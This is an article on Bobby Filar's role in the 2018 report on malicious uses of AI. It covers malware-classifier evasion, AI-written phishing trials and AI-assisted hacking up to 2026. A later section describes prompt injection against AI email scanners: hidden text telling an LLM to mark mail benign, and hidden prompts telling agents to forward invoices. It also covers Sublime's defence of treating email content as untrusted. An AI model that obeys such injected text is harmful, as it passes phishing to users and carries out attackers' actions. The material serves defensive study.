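# Bobby Filar and the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

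## The report and how Filar came to contribute

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how criminals, states and others could use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, and what researchers and governments could do about it. Many of its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI laboratories. Two others, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, worked at Endgame, a cybersecurity company in Arlington, Virginia, where Filar was a principal data scientist.

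Greenberg (2014) reported in *Inside Endgame*, for Forbes, that Endgame had spent its early years building and selling US military and intelligence agencies "zero-day exploits", code that abuses a software flaw nobody has yet identified. By then a new chief executive was moving the company towards defence, and by the time of the 2018 report it sold software that protects individual computers. Filar worked there from 2015, after four years at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, according to his CV. He stayed on when the search-software company Elastic bought Endgame in October 2019, in a deal Elastic (2019) put at $234 million. In 2022 he left for Sublime Security, which makes email security software. He is now its Head of AI, according to the company's staff profile, *Bobby Filar*.

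### The workshop and the draft

The report grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Both institutes studied large-scale risks to humanity, and they organised the workshop with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. Automated hacking was on the agenda, along with targeted propaganda and autonomous weapons.

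On the first day, specialists gave background talks, and participants then split into groups to discuss first threats and then defences. A smaller group came back on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but not attribute it to anyone.

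Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and their own research, then sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts in the relevant fields. *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the AI company OpenAI's announcement of the report, describes almost a year of sustained work. The announcement is dated 20 February 2018, exactly a year after the workshop ended. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) counted 14 institutions among the report's 26 authors. She wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose grant had paid for part of the work.

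### The framework

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Because the definition depends on intent, the report excludes biased algorithms, accidents with badly designed systems, mass unemployment, and a race between developers who cut corners on safety. They also limit themselves to technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that looked plausible within five years, by early 2023. They warn, however, that their scenarios are illustrations and that some might not prove feasible in that time.

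"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, on the people who use them, and on AI systems themselves. Physical security covers drones, autonomous vehicles and other machines that can injure people or damage property. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception, such as faked video.

Under all three lies a list of properties of AI, from which the authors derive what attackers stand to gain:

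- AI is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that searches software for flaws helps whoever runs it.
- AI systems are often efficient (faster or cheaper than a person at a given task) and scalable (more computing power or more copies get more of the task done).
- They can exceed human ability.
- They let an attacker stay anonymous and at a psychological distance from the victim.
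- Advances spread quickly, because researchers publish openly and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks.
- AI systems have unsolved weaknesses of their own. In data poisoning an attacker plants training data that makes a system learn mistakes. An adversarial example is an input built so that a system misclassifies it.

From these the authors expect three changes: existing threats expand, new ones appear, and the typical character of threats shifts.

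The report's main example of expansion is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract information or prompt an action. Ordinary phishing takes little effort but rarely works on any one recipient, so it is worthwhile only in bulk. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one target, works better but takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to choose a worthwhile victim, research that person's contacts, and write something a contact might plausibly send. If software takes over part of that labour, more people can carry out the attack, existing attackers can do so more often, and both can target people who were not previously worth the effort. Anonymity and distance may add attackers who would otherwise have held back.

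New threats come from AI's superhuman abilities and from its own weaknesses. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, but speech synthesis was starting to do it. AI could also steer every drone in a swarm, which no team of people could do. An attacker could fool a self-driving car by making small changes to a stop sign that a person would ignore. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicts that attacks will also change in character, becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

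"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" bases these predictions on the properties of AI, with little record of real attacks to check them against, and makes them conditional on defenders failing to develop adequate defences. The three predicted changes are not equally well supported. Expansion requires only that attacks that already work fall in cost, which is a fairly modest assumption. The claim about superhuman attacks requires AI to do things in the field that it had mostly done in laboratories and games.

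### Filar's share

The report's appendix lists 36 participants in the Oxford meeting, 16 of whom became authors. Neither Filar nor Hyrum Anderson is on the list (the Anderson who appears there is Ross Anderson, of Cambridge). The appendix contradicts VICE's account, which said that 26 researchers had gathered in Oxford.

The title page lists the authors in order of contribution, with Filar tenth and Anderson eleventh. The first eight had all attended the workshop. Ten authors had not, and of these only Thomas Zeitzoff of American University is listed above Filar. Eight people who had attended are listed below him, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. That is a high place for someone who joined the project late, but the order does not show how much the ninth, tenth and eleventh authors' contributions differed, and the authors do not say who wrote which passage.

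Filar gave his fullest account of his role in May 2018, in an interview for the CyberWire cybersecurity podcast episode *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that he and Anderson joined specifically to work on the cybersecurity part, after others had laid the groundwork and chosen the three domains. The authors then met remotely and debated in chat rooms and shared documents. He remembered "twenty-two opinions" to reconcile, though the final report had 26 authors. The Oxford and Cambridge researchers did the final editing, and OpenAI helped with publicity.

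On this account, the general framework was in place before Filar arrived, and, judging by the workshop agenda, so was the idea that AI might automate hacking. Filar and Anderson, both from Endgame, could add working knowledge of how machine learning behaves inside security products. The reference list supports this, as it includes two papers they wrote with others, one on machine-generated internet domain names and one on evading malware detectors. The passages that draw on those papers are the most likely to be their work, though any co-author could have cited them.

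Filar also recalled that the specialists in political and physical security asked the pair about how the security industry handles dangerous knowledge, including vulnerability disclosure. In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the affected party before publishing it, to allow time for a fix. In the same interview, Filar talked about bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. One of the report's four recommendations is to import such practices into AI. Filar's recollection is consistent with his having influenced that recommendation, but he did not claim it as his.

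Filar's account of the report's origin differs from the official one. He thought that most of the researchers had come together after a December 2016 conference, where a panel discussed safety, ethics and norms for AI research, and that about six months of preparation followed. The conference does not appear in the appendix, which starts with the Oxford workshop. Both accounts could be right, since the December panel might well have led to the February workshop. But Filar was describing events from before he joined, and he hedged with "I think" and "I believe", so the appendix is more reliable on dates. He now describes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* on his website as the product of a 2017 workshop. If his estimate of six months is roughly correct, he and Anderson probably joined around the middle of 2017.

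Filar told CyberWire that the authors did not want a call to arms about a "robot apocalypse". They wanted something pragmatic, and closer to policy than to what the mainstream press was writing. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the launch announcement, was more dramatic, calling the report a "clarion call" and describing threats in the coming decade. In it, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said the report imagined the next five to ten years. The main analysis stops at five, though a closing chapter on the balance between attack and defence looks further ahead.

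The authors also disagreed about how bad the outlook was. Filar said they were "split in a lot of ways" over whether everything was bad or everything was fine, and his own answer was a little of both. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many disagreements remained among them. Overall, they are hopeful where they can see a defence that needs little coordination and suits existing incentives, as with much of the work of securing AI systems. They are more pessimistic about protecting people from manipulation. A sentence in the report is therefore weak evidence of what Filar believed, unless he said the same thing elsewhere.

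### Terms from machine learning

Machine learning means building systems that improve at a task through experience. Filar told CyberWire that AI is at its core mostly machine learning and statistics, and he divided it into three kinds.

In supervised learning, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer. A program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels, and then labels new examples. Spam filters work this way, and so do malware classifiers, which classify files as malicious or harmless. Older antivirus programs compare files against signatures, the identifying marks of catalogued malware, and can miss new malware. Products sold as "next-generation" antivirus use a classifier to try to recognise malware that nobody has catalogued.

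A classifier depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Filar described one whose malware samples all come from Russia and China, which will probably flag a harmless Russian or Chinese language pack the first time an employee downloads one. Attackers also change their methods, so a model becomes less accurate if its makers seldom retrain it.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The program groups data by similarity, and people then work out what the groups mean, often using them to produce labels.

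In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward based on how well it did, adjusts, and tries again, perhaps millions of times. It needs only a score, not examples of correct solutions. This makes the method attractive to an attacker, since a malware classifier's verdict on a file can serve as the reward. A program can then learn by trial and error which changes to a malicious file lead the classifier to judge it harmless. Altering a malicious input in this way is called evasion. Defenders can respond with adversarial training, in which they generate such altered files themselves, label them malicious, and retrain the classifier on them so that it catches similar ones.

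Prompt injection, a related attack, became prominent only after the report, with AI systems that read and act on ordinary text. An attacker adds text to an email or a web page, often hidden from human readers, so that an AI system processing it follows the attacker's instructions. Sublime Security lists a June 2026 article by Filar on a case in which the injected text was meant to get a message past an AI-based detector, which is another form of evasion.

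## Attacks on AI-based security software

The 2018 report's passage on evading detection relies largely on research from Endgame, a company that sold an endpoint detection and response platform. These platforms watch individual computers for signs of an intrusion and often include next-generation antivirus. Brundage and colleagues put the market for them at $500 million and judge them fairly effective against ordinary, human-written malware, but add that AI systems may be able to learn to evade them.

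The report cites three studies as evidence, each with at least one Endgame author. Filar and Hyrum Anderson co-wrote two of them, one on generating internet domain names and one on altering malicious files. Anderson also co-wrote the third, by Anant Kharkar and others (2017), which the report describes as crafting malicious documents that could evade PDF malware classifiers. That description looks like a mistake, because the paper's title in the reference list is "Approaches to Evading Windows PE Malware Classifiers", and PE is the format of Windows programs. Someone may have confused it with *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), a PDF study by Xu, Qi and Evans, Endgame's collaborators at the University of Virginia. They made random changes to malicious PDFs and searched for versions that still worked but looked harmless to the classifier. Anderson probably wouldn't have misdescribed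 his own paper, so the apparent error is weak evidence that another author wrote or reworked the sentence.

### Generating domain names

Malware on an infected computer usually has to contact its operator for instructions. If it always used the same address, defenders could block that address. Many malware families therefore use a domain generation algorithm, which turns a secret starting number into hundreds to tens of thousands of new domain names a day. The operator can compute the same list and needs to register only one name on it, while the defender has to block them all. Simple algorithms produce names like "pwitjnggjfagm", so defenders train classifiers to spot them by their spelling.

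Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, asked whether a neural network could invent domain names that such a classifier would miss, and whether training on those names would then improve the classifier. They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct names from a list of the million most popular websites, so that it learned what real names look like. They then split it into two competing models, together known as a generative adversarial network. The generator turned random numbers into new names, and the detector tried to tell those names from real ones. In each round they trained the detector on the generator's output, then trained the generator to fool it. After three rounds there was little left to improve. The finished generator, DeepDGA, produced names such as "laner", "firiaps" and "statpottxy".

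The researchers tested whether DeepDGA's names would also fool a detector it had not been trained against. They built a separate classifier that used hand-picked features, such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants, and trained it on real names, names from ten existing algorithms and names from DeepDGA. It caught 48% of DeepDGA's names, compared with 85% to 100% for each of the existing algorithms. A classifier trained only to tell DeepDGA's names from real ones caught about 93%. A defender with samples of DeepDGA's output can therefore catch most of its names.

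Brundage and colleagues overstate the result when they write that human and machine observers could not distinguish these domains from legitimate ones. The general classifier caught almost half of them, and *DeepDGA* reports no test on people.

Retraining had small, mixed effects. The researchers held back one of the ten families at a time, trained the classifier on the other nine, and measured how much of the unseen family it caught while wrongly flagging 1% of real names. They repeated this with 10,000 DeepDGA names added to the training data. Detection rose by four percentage points for three families and by one point for a fourth. It did not change for another four and fell by two and three points for the remaining two. The average gain across the ten families was less than one point.

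The DeepDGA paper acknowledges that such networks take "substantial art" to train. It also warns that DeepDGA's names are meant to resemble real ones, so a classifier that learns to reject them may start rejecting real ones too. The paper considers only the names, but a defender can often use context, such as which computer asked for the address. Later researchers tried cruder methods. According to the *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024), a program called CharBot aims to get past the same kind of classifier by changing two random characters in a genuine domain name.

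### Altering malicious files

Disguising malware is harder than inventing a domain name, because the altered file still has to run. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) tried to do it with as little information as possible about the classifier they were trying to evade. Most earlier attacks had required details of how the classifier worked, or at least its score for each file. Their program received only the classifier's label for a file, malicious or harmless. Filar was the third of five authors. The team had already presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in July 2017 (Black Hat, *Bot vs. Bot for Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, 2017), at about the time he and Anderson probably joined the report.

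Filar explained the method to CyberWire by comparing it to an under-age student trying to get into a bar. The student first wears a hat to look older, and the bouncer says no. Growing a beard helps a little. The student then gets in with a fake ID, having found "the hole in the process". The attacking program likewise alters a file, gets a verdict and tries again. Filar added that some antivirus products also return a confidence score, which helps an attacker further by showing whether a change brought the file closer to passing, even if it is still caught. An attacker can do all of this offline and send the victim only the finished version.

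VirusTotal, a Google service, checks an uploaded file against more than 60 security tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an attacker could produce many variants of the same malicious code with AI and use the service to find out which one best evades the tools.

Anderson and colleagues trained a classifier on 100,000 files and set it to catch about 90% of malware while wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless files. The attacking program could make up to ten changes to each file, choosing from a fixed set that should have left the file's behaviour intact. It received a reward of 10 if the classifier judged the result harmless and 0 otherwise. They trained the attacking program separately on four collections of malware, allowing 50,000 changes each time, and then tested it on 200 new files from each collection. For comparison, they also made changes at random.

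| Malware collection | Evaded after learned changes | Evaded after random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

These rates count only files that the classifier had caught in their original form. Training added very little, since random changes evaded the classifier almost as often. On 200 files, a gap of one percentage point is two files, and the largest gap, for ransomware, is about six files, which could easily be luck. The trained program did succeed with fewer changes in three of the four collections.

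The experiment does show that the classifier was fragile, and commercial scanners seemed to share the weakness. When the researchers uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, the median number of scanners that flagged a file from the mixed collection fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after learned changes and to 16 after random ones. They caution that the scanners on VirusTotal are not the vendors' full products.

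The researchers also ran ten of the altered files in a virtual machine, and only eight worked properly. Some of the "evasions" in the table may therefore be broken files that could not have harmed anyone. The researchers also expected their results to be better than a real attacker's, because their program represented each file using the same features as the classifier it was attacking.

Later reinforcement-learning attacks were much more successful. *MERLIN* (2022) reported a 70% evasion rate against a well-known commercial antivirus product. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) still assume that evasion can make malware classifiers err.

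### Adversarial training and help for analysts

Filar's answer was adversarial training. He told CyberWire that malware altered so that it no longer looks like the original is no less dangerous, and he described the training as part of a wider practice of routinely attacking one's own product. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" makes the related complaint that relatively little work had gone into making AI-based defences robust against attackers who expect them, and adds that using machine learning for defence can itself give attackers more to attack.

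The 2018 study gives this approach modest support. Anderson and colleagues took the 1,543 evasive ransomware files that their attacking program had found during training, added them to the classifier's training data and retrained it. The program's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight files out of 200. The researchers reused the attacking program they had already trained, so the result does not show how the improved classifier would fare against one retrained from scratch.

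They also warn that a classifier retrained on the altered files might learn to recognise the editing software instead of the malware, because that software left traces such as unusual labels inside the files. The classifier would then do well in the test but offer little protection against an attacker with different tools. They say careless adversarial training could amount to poisoning one's own data, and they cite Hu and Tan, who found that retraining on evasive samples had limited effect.

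Filar's case for adversarial training is reasonable, but his own two studies give it only limited support. The training produced small gains in both, and both papers describe a way it could backfire.

The report also cites a third paper by Filar, written without Anderson, as an example of AI helping defenders. For *Ask Me Anything* (2017), Filar, Seymour and Park interviewed and observed several security teams, some at work and some in mock attacks. They estimated that analysts spend half of a shift sorting alerts from security software. Junior analysts often did not know what an alert meant, and many kept two or three browser tabs open to piece together a single incident.

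They responded with Artemis, a chat interface to Endgame's platform. An analyst types a question in ordinary English. The software picks out specific items, such as file names or internet addresses, determines what the analyst wants to do, and runs the matching query on the company's computers. It prompts the analyst for any missing information. A misunderstanding could do damage, for instance if Artemis treated a request to search for a running program as a command to shut it down. To make this less likely, its developers restricted the vocabulary that could trigger dangerous commands and added a confirmation step.

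Junior analysts found the conversations useful for building complicated queries. Several senior analysts were sceptical at first but came to use Artemis as a kind of command line, though they still preferred to write scripts for bulk searches. The company that made Artemis gathered these reactions through interviews and observation. Filar and colleagues did not measure whether analysts worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

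### Prompt injection against email scanners

Artemis took its instructions from an analyst who wanted it to work, but two AI agents from Sublime Security, where Filar now leads AI work, have to read what attackers write, which gives attackers a chance at prompt injection. Sublime released both agents, which are built on large language models, in 2025. One examines emails that users have reported as suspicious, and the other writes new detection rules for attacks that the system missed.

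SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, that the security company StrongestLayer analysed. The email contained an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any "LLM" (large language model) to classify it as benign. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a later campaign that tried to steal passwords and included text aimed at AI scanners.

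Direct commands of this kind seem to be the exception. In a post of 5 May 2026, reported by IT Brew, Luke Wescott and Anna Bertiger of Sublime Security described a more ordinary tactic, in which attackers pad a phishing email with a large amount of hidden, harmless-looking text. One of Sublime's examples is a fake cloud-storage renewal notice with marketing material hidden in its code. Wescott told IT Brew that attackers were "seeing what they can get away with". Another possible case comes from outside the companies that sell these scanners. In *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment*, Kopriva (2026) reported finding an unusual phishing attachment at a client and asked whether its padding was meant to evade AI-based detection.

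Padding is similar in principle to the attacks Filar studied at Endgame. The attacker leaves the harmful part unchanged and surrounds it with features that the model associates with harmless material.

Filar and Luthra (2026) describe Sublime's response in *AI safety evolved*, a post by the company about its own product that ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. They say Sublime keeps its instructions to the agent separate from the email, and labels the parts an attacker controls, such as the subject, body, links and attachments, as untrusted. Sublime tells the model to treat everything in those parts as evidence to analyse and never as a command. An email containing "classify this as safe" would then be treated as more suspicious because of that instruction.

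A language model still has to interpret a rule like this, and the rule may fail. Filar therefore puts more weight on permissions in *Secure-by-Design Agents*. A separate layer of software checks whether the agent is allowed to do whatever an injected prompt leads it to attempt. This limits the damage if an attacker wants the agent to delete messages or leak data. It does much less against an attacker who only wants the agent to call a phishing email safe, because giving a verdict is the agent's job and needs no special permission.

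The main protection Filar and Luthra describe against wrong verdicts is a confidence level that the agent gives with each verdict. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the verdict becomes "unknown" and the email goes to a human analyst. This works only if the confidence levels are well calibrated, meaning that they closely match actual accuracy, and the company says it checks this.

They give a hypothetical case in which an agent marks 1,000 test emails as malicious with high confidence, and people have already labelled those emails correctly. If 97% of the verdicts are right one month and 91% are right after a change to the model, errors have risen from 30 to 90, and the company holds back the new version. The company also uses the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A wrong prediction made with 90% confidence adds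 0.81 to the total, while one made with 60% confidence adds 0.36, so confident errors raise the score most.

The example warrants caution for two reasons. First, it concerns harmless emails wrongly marked as malicious, whereas a successful prompt injection causes a malicious email to be marked as safe. Filar and Luthra say they measure reliability for each type of verdict, but they publish no results. Second, they write that such a decline "blocks release", but later list a commitment to blocking releases among their plans, so the rule may not have been in force in June 2026.

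They are fairly open about other gaps. Sublime does not rank the signals behind a verdict, so it cannot say which one was decisive. It has not fully specified what each agent may do with its tools, which matters because Filar relies heavily on permissions. They also accept that no AI model is completely safe from prompt injection. Some injected prompts try to make an agent act, not merely misjudge an email. Sublime Security's *Email security beyond the inbound threat* mentions an invoice-fraud campaign in which hidden prompts told AI agents to forward the invoice to the accounts department.

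In 2018 Filar warned about models going stale, and Sublime Security now says it monitors its models daily for drift. The company also tests each change to its agents against a collection of real prompt injections. Filar and Luthra plan to add an attacking agent, which would write malicious emails and look for ones that Sublime's analyst agent marks as safe. They would add those emails to the test collection. The design is much the same as that of Endgame's malware experiment, which used Windows programs instead of emails.

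## Automated phishing and vulnerability discovery

The main economic argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is that software can weaken two trade-offs for attackers by doing the labour of research and writing. Brundage and colleagues write that attackers usually have to trade scale, as in bulk phishing, against effectiveness, as in spear phishing. Attackers who want only certain victims, such as rich people or members of a political group, face a similar trade-off because someone has to find those people.

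In an invented example, an attacker has $1,000 to spend on phishing messages, and a victim is anyone who hands over a password.

| Method | Cost per message | Messages for $1,000 | Success rate | Victims | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | $0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | $50 |
| Hand-written | $10 | 100 | 10% | 10 | $100 |
| Automated and personalised | $0.10 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $5 |

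The automated messages are far less persuasive than the hand-written ones and cost a hundred times as much as the bulk ones, yet they produce by far the most victims. The cost per victim also determines who is worth attacking. Someone whose password would earn the attacker $60 is not worth targeting with the hand-written campaign, which costs $100 per victim, but is worth targeting with the automated one.

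The advantage depends on the automated messages being reasonably good. If their success rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, each victim would cost $50 and the attacker would do just as well with bulk mail. The example also leaves out the work that follows a successful message. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to automate some of this work too, including payment processing and conversations with ransomware victims, and to use machine learning to estimate who could pay. They acknowledged that large campaigns give each target little human attention and give defenders more examples to learn from, but thought attackers might more than make up for this by varying the details for each target and adjusting their tactics as results came in.

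### Phishing

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees to be hack-proof. She sees a Facebook advert for a model-train sale near her house, asks for a brochure by email and opens it. The brochure contains malware, which steals her username and password when she logs back in to the robot's controls. An AI system had worked out from her online profile and other public information that model trains would tempt her, and a freelancer had then built the attack around that. The AI system did only the research, but Filar told CyberWire that researching a spear-phishing target could take several hours.

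The report's real-world example came from ZeroFOX, a social media security company in Baltimore. Seymour and Tully (2016), in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote and posted phishing tweets automatically. From a list of Twitter users, it picked those who looked valuable or easy to fool. It found the topics each target tweeted about most and the hour when they were most active. It generated a tweet on one of those topics, addressed to the target and containing a shortened link, and posted it during that hour.

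The researchers used two kinds of text generator. One was a neural network that they trained on more than two million tweets. Training took five and a half days on a rented computer and cost about $86, at 65 cents an hour. The other was a Markov model, which chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous word in the target's own posts. It trains in seconds but often produces nonsense. Both suited Twitter, where people were used to broken English.

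In the pilot experiment described in Seymour and Tully's slides, SNAP_R sent 90 tweets to people using the hashtag #cat. The click rate was 17% after two hours and between 30% and 66% after two days. The range is wide because the researchers could not tell where many of the clicks came from. They traced 27 clicks, or 30%, to Twitter. Others had no known source and may have come from bots. Counting every unique location gives 66%.

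For comparison, the researchers cited click rates from earlier studies by other people: 5% to 14% for bulk phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing. The ZeroFOX paper describes no comparison group that received untailored tweets. The researchers also held a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a person, who reached about 200 people and got 49 clicks. SNAP_R reached 819 and got 275. Those are rates of roughly 25% and 34%, so most of the program's advantage came from volume. The person was copying and pasting messages, so the contest was a poor test against real spear phishing.

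Filar remembered the results as more dramatic than they were. He told CyberWire that effectiveness had risen from 5–10% to 60–70%, and that the researchers had tried the system on "a bunch of their friends". The targets were users of a cat hashtag, the baseline for bulk phishing went up to 14%, and 66% was the most generous reading of the data. He concluded that the cost was now low enough for attackers to consider the method, which still holds with the correct figures, since even 30% is at least twice the rate for bulk phishing. Brundage and colleagues were more careful and reported only "a high rate of clicks".

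A much larger trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. It targeted about 7,700 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's phishing training. Software searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. One language model wrote a profile of the person, and another used it to write an email from a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organiser. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email.

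| Type of email | Sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The AI-written personalised emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The emails an expert wrote by hand worked more than twice as well but took nearly 12 hours in total, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The AI-written emails were so cheap that their lower success rate hardly mattered, which is very close to what "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted in 2018.

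Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this is probably an overestimate. Most people who received generic emails had no information about themselves online, unlike those who received personalised ones. About 600 people who did have such information also received generic emails, and their click rates averaged just under 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across six small groups. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.7 times that average. Even this difference may be partly due to the subject of the emails, since the generic ones were about a password reset and a staff survey.

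Personalisation also worked worst on the people with the most information online. Only 6.3% of them clicked, compared with more than 12% of those with less. Looking into why, the researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details. The attackers in the 2018 report's scenario about Jackie might have had the same problem.

However, the university had warned its staff to expect phishing, and the researchers used small, freely available models well behind the best of 2026, so they regard their click rates as a lower bound. An earlier trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), used stronger models on 101 recruited participants. More than half clicked on the AI-written emails, according to *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong. Spam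 filters may not help much. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on their emails, it flagged one out of 3,949.

The prediction that AI would make personalised phishing cheap has therefore proved correct. It is harder to say how far criminals have switched to using AI, because this evidence all comes from experiments and recipients usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote an email.

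### Finding software flaws

Fuzzing finds flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes or other odd behaviour. Many software companies fuzz their own products. Simple fuzzing is wasteful because most random inputs fail some early check and never reach the code where a flaw might be. Brundage and colleagues imagined adding a neural network that learns to recognise "interesting" states of the program, so that the fuzzer can concentrate on inputs that lead to them. They compared this to the Go program AlphaGo, which uses neural networks to decide which positions are worth exploring.

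In the report's scenario, large companies and some Western governments use the technique first, which makes their systems more secure. A year or two later, criminal groups in eastern Europe use it to build WannaLaugh, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data or devices until the victim pays) that they keep updating with dozens of newly found exploits. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and internet-connected household devices do not. WannaLaugh infects one device on a wifi network and waits for others to join. Tens of millions of people pay €300 each, for a total of at least €3 billion. Software makers stop it by having uninfected machines break into infected ones and remove the malware, but this disables millions more devices and disrupts heating and lighting systems.

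The same tool helps defenders because a software maker can run it before an attacker does and fix the flaws it finds. But someone has to write each fix, and users have to install it. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, and keep using it against any device its owner never updates.

In 2018 machines were still fairly weak at finding software vulnerabilities. In 2016 DARPA, the US military research agency, had held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which teams' programs attacked one another while defending themselves. The winning program did poorly when it later competed against human experts.

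*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered a speech by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

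Martin reported that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation of vulnerabilities rise in line with their discovery. Horne worried that attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations had tolerated for far too long. WannaLaugh also depends on organisations neglecting such flaws.

The 2018 report correctly predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws and that both attackers and defenders would benefit. However, the major surge came in 2026, about three years after the report's five-year forecast period ended. The report offered WannaLaugh as an illustration rather than a prediction, and the NCSC's account of the attacks in autumn 2026 describes nothing like it.

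### When attackers adopted AI

Brundage and colleagues wrote in February 2018 that they knew of no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks. The only disclosed offensive uses of AI were experiments by security researchers. The group thought attacks would probably begin soon, if they had not already, and might be hard to recognise. It also cited a survey of attendees at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.

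In May 2018, Filar told CyberWire that there had been "no outright uses" of AI in attacks. He agreed with his interviewer that attackers preferred cheaper methods because those still worked. He predicted that as defenders used machine learning to block the easier attacks, attackers would have to become more sophisticated and would turn to machine learning too.

He also said "we may start seeing that" in the next "twelve to twenty-four months" (May 2019 to May 2020), depending on whether attackers decided it was worth the effort. He had just described how AI could alter malware until it got past antivirus software, so "that" probably referred to this method and not to AI-enabled attacks in general.

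The clearest early case of AI carrying out most of an attack came much later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers misused the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, from researching targets to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

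In 2026 the tools became easier to obtain. Artex, a free hacking program released in July, uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. The FBI warned in November that criminals and states were using it, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reported an attack that the Commission first detected on 22 October. It disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it; POLITICO reported that it was Artex. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported an attack using an AI tool.

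The NCSC's view changed quickly that autumn. In September, software patches had reached record numbers, but there was still no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It said attackers were combining hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect on a network. The NCSC said that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

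This fits the report's prediction that AI would expand existing threats, because more people can now carry out familiar attacks, and do so faster. It also supports the report's warning about dual-use technology, since the NCSC says these programs began as red-teaming tools. The NCSC's account contains much weaker evidence of wholly new kinds of attack.

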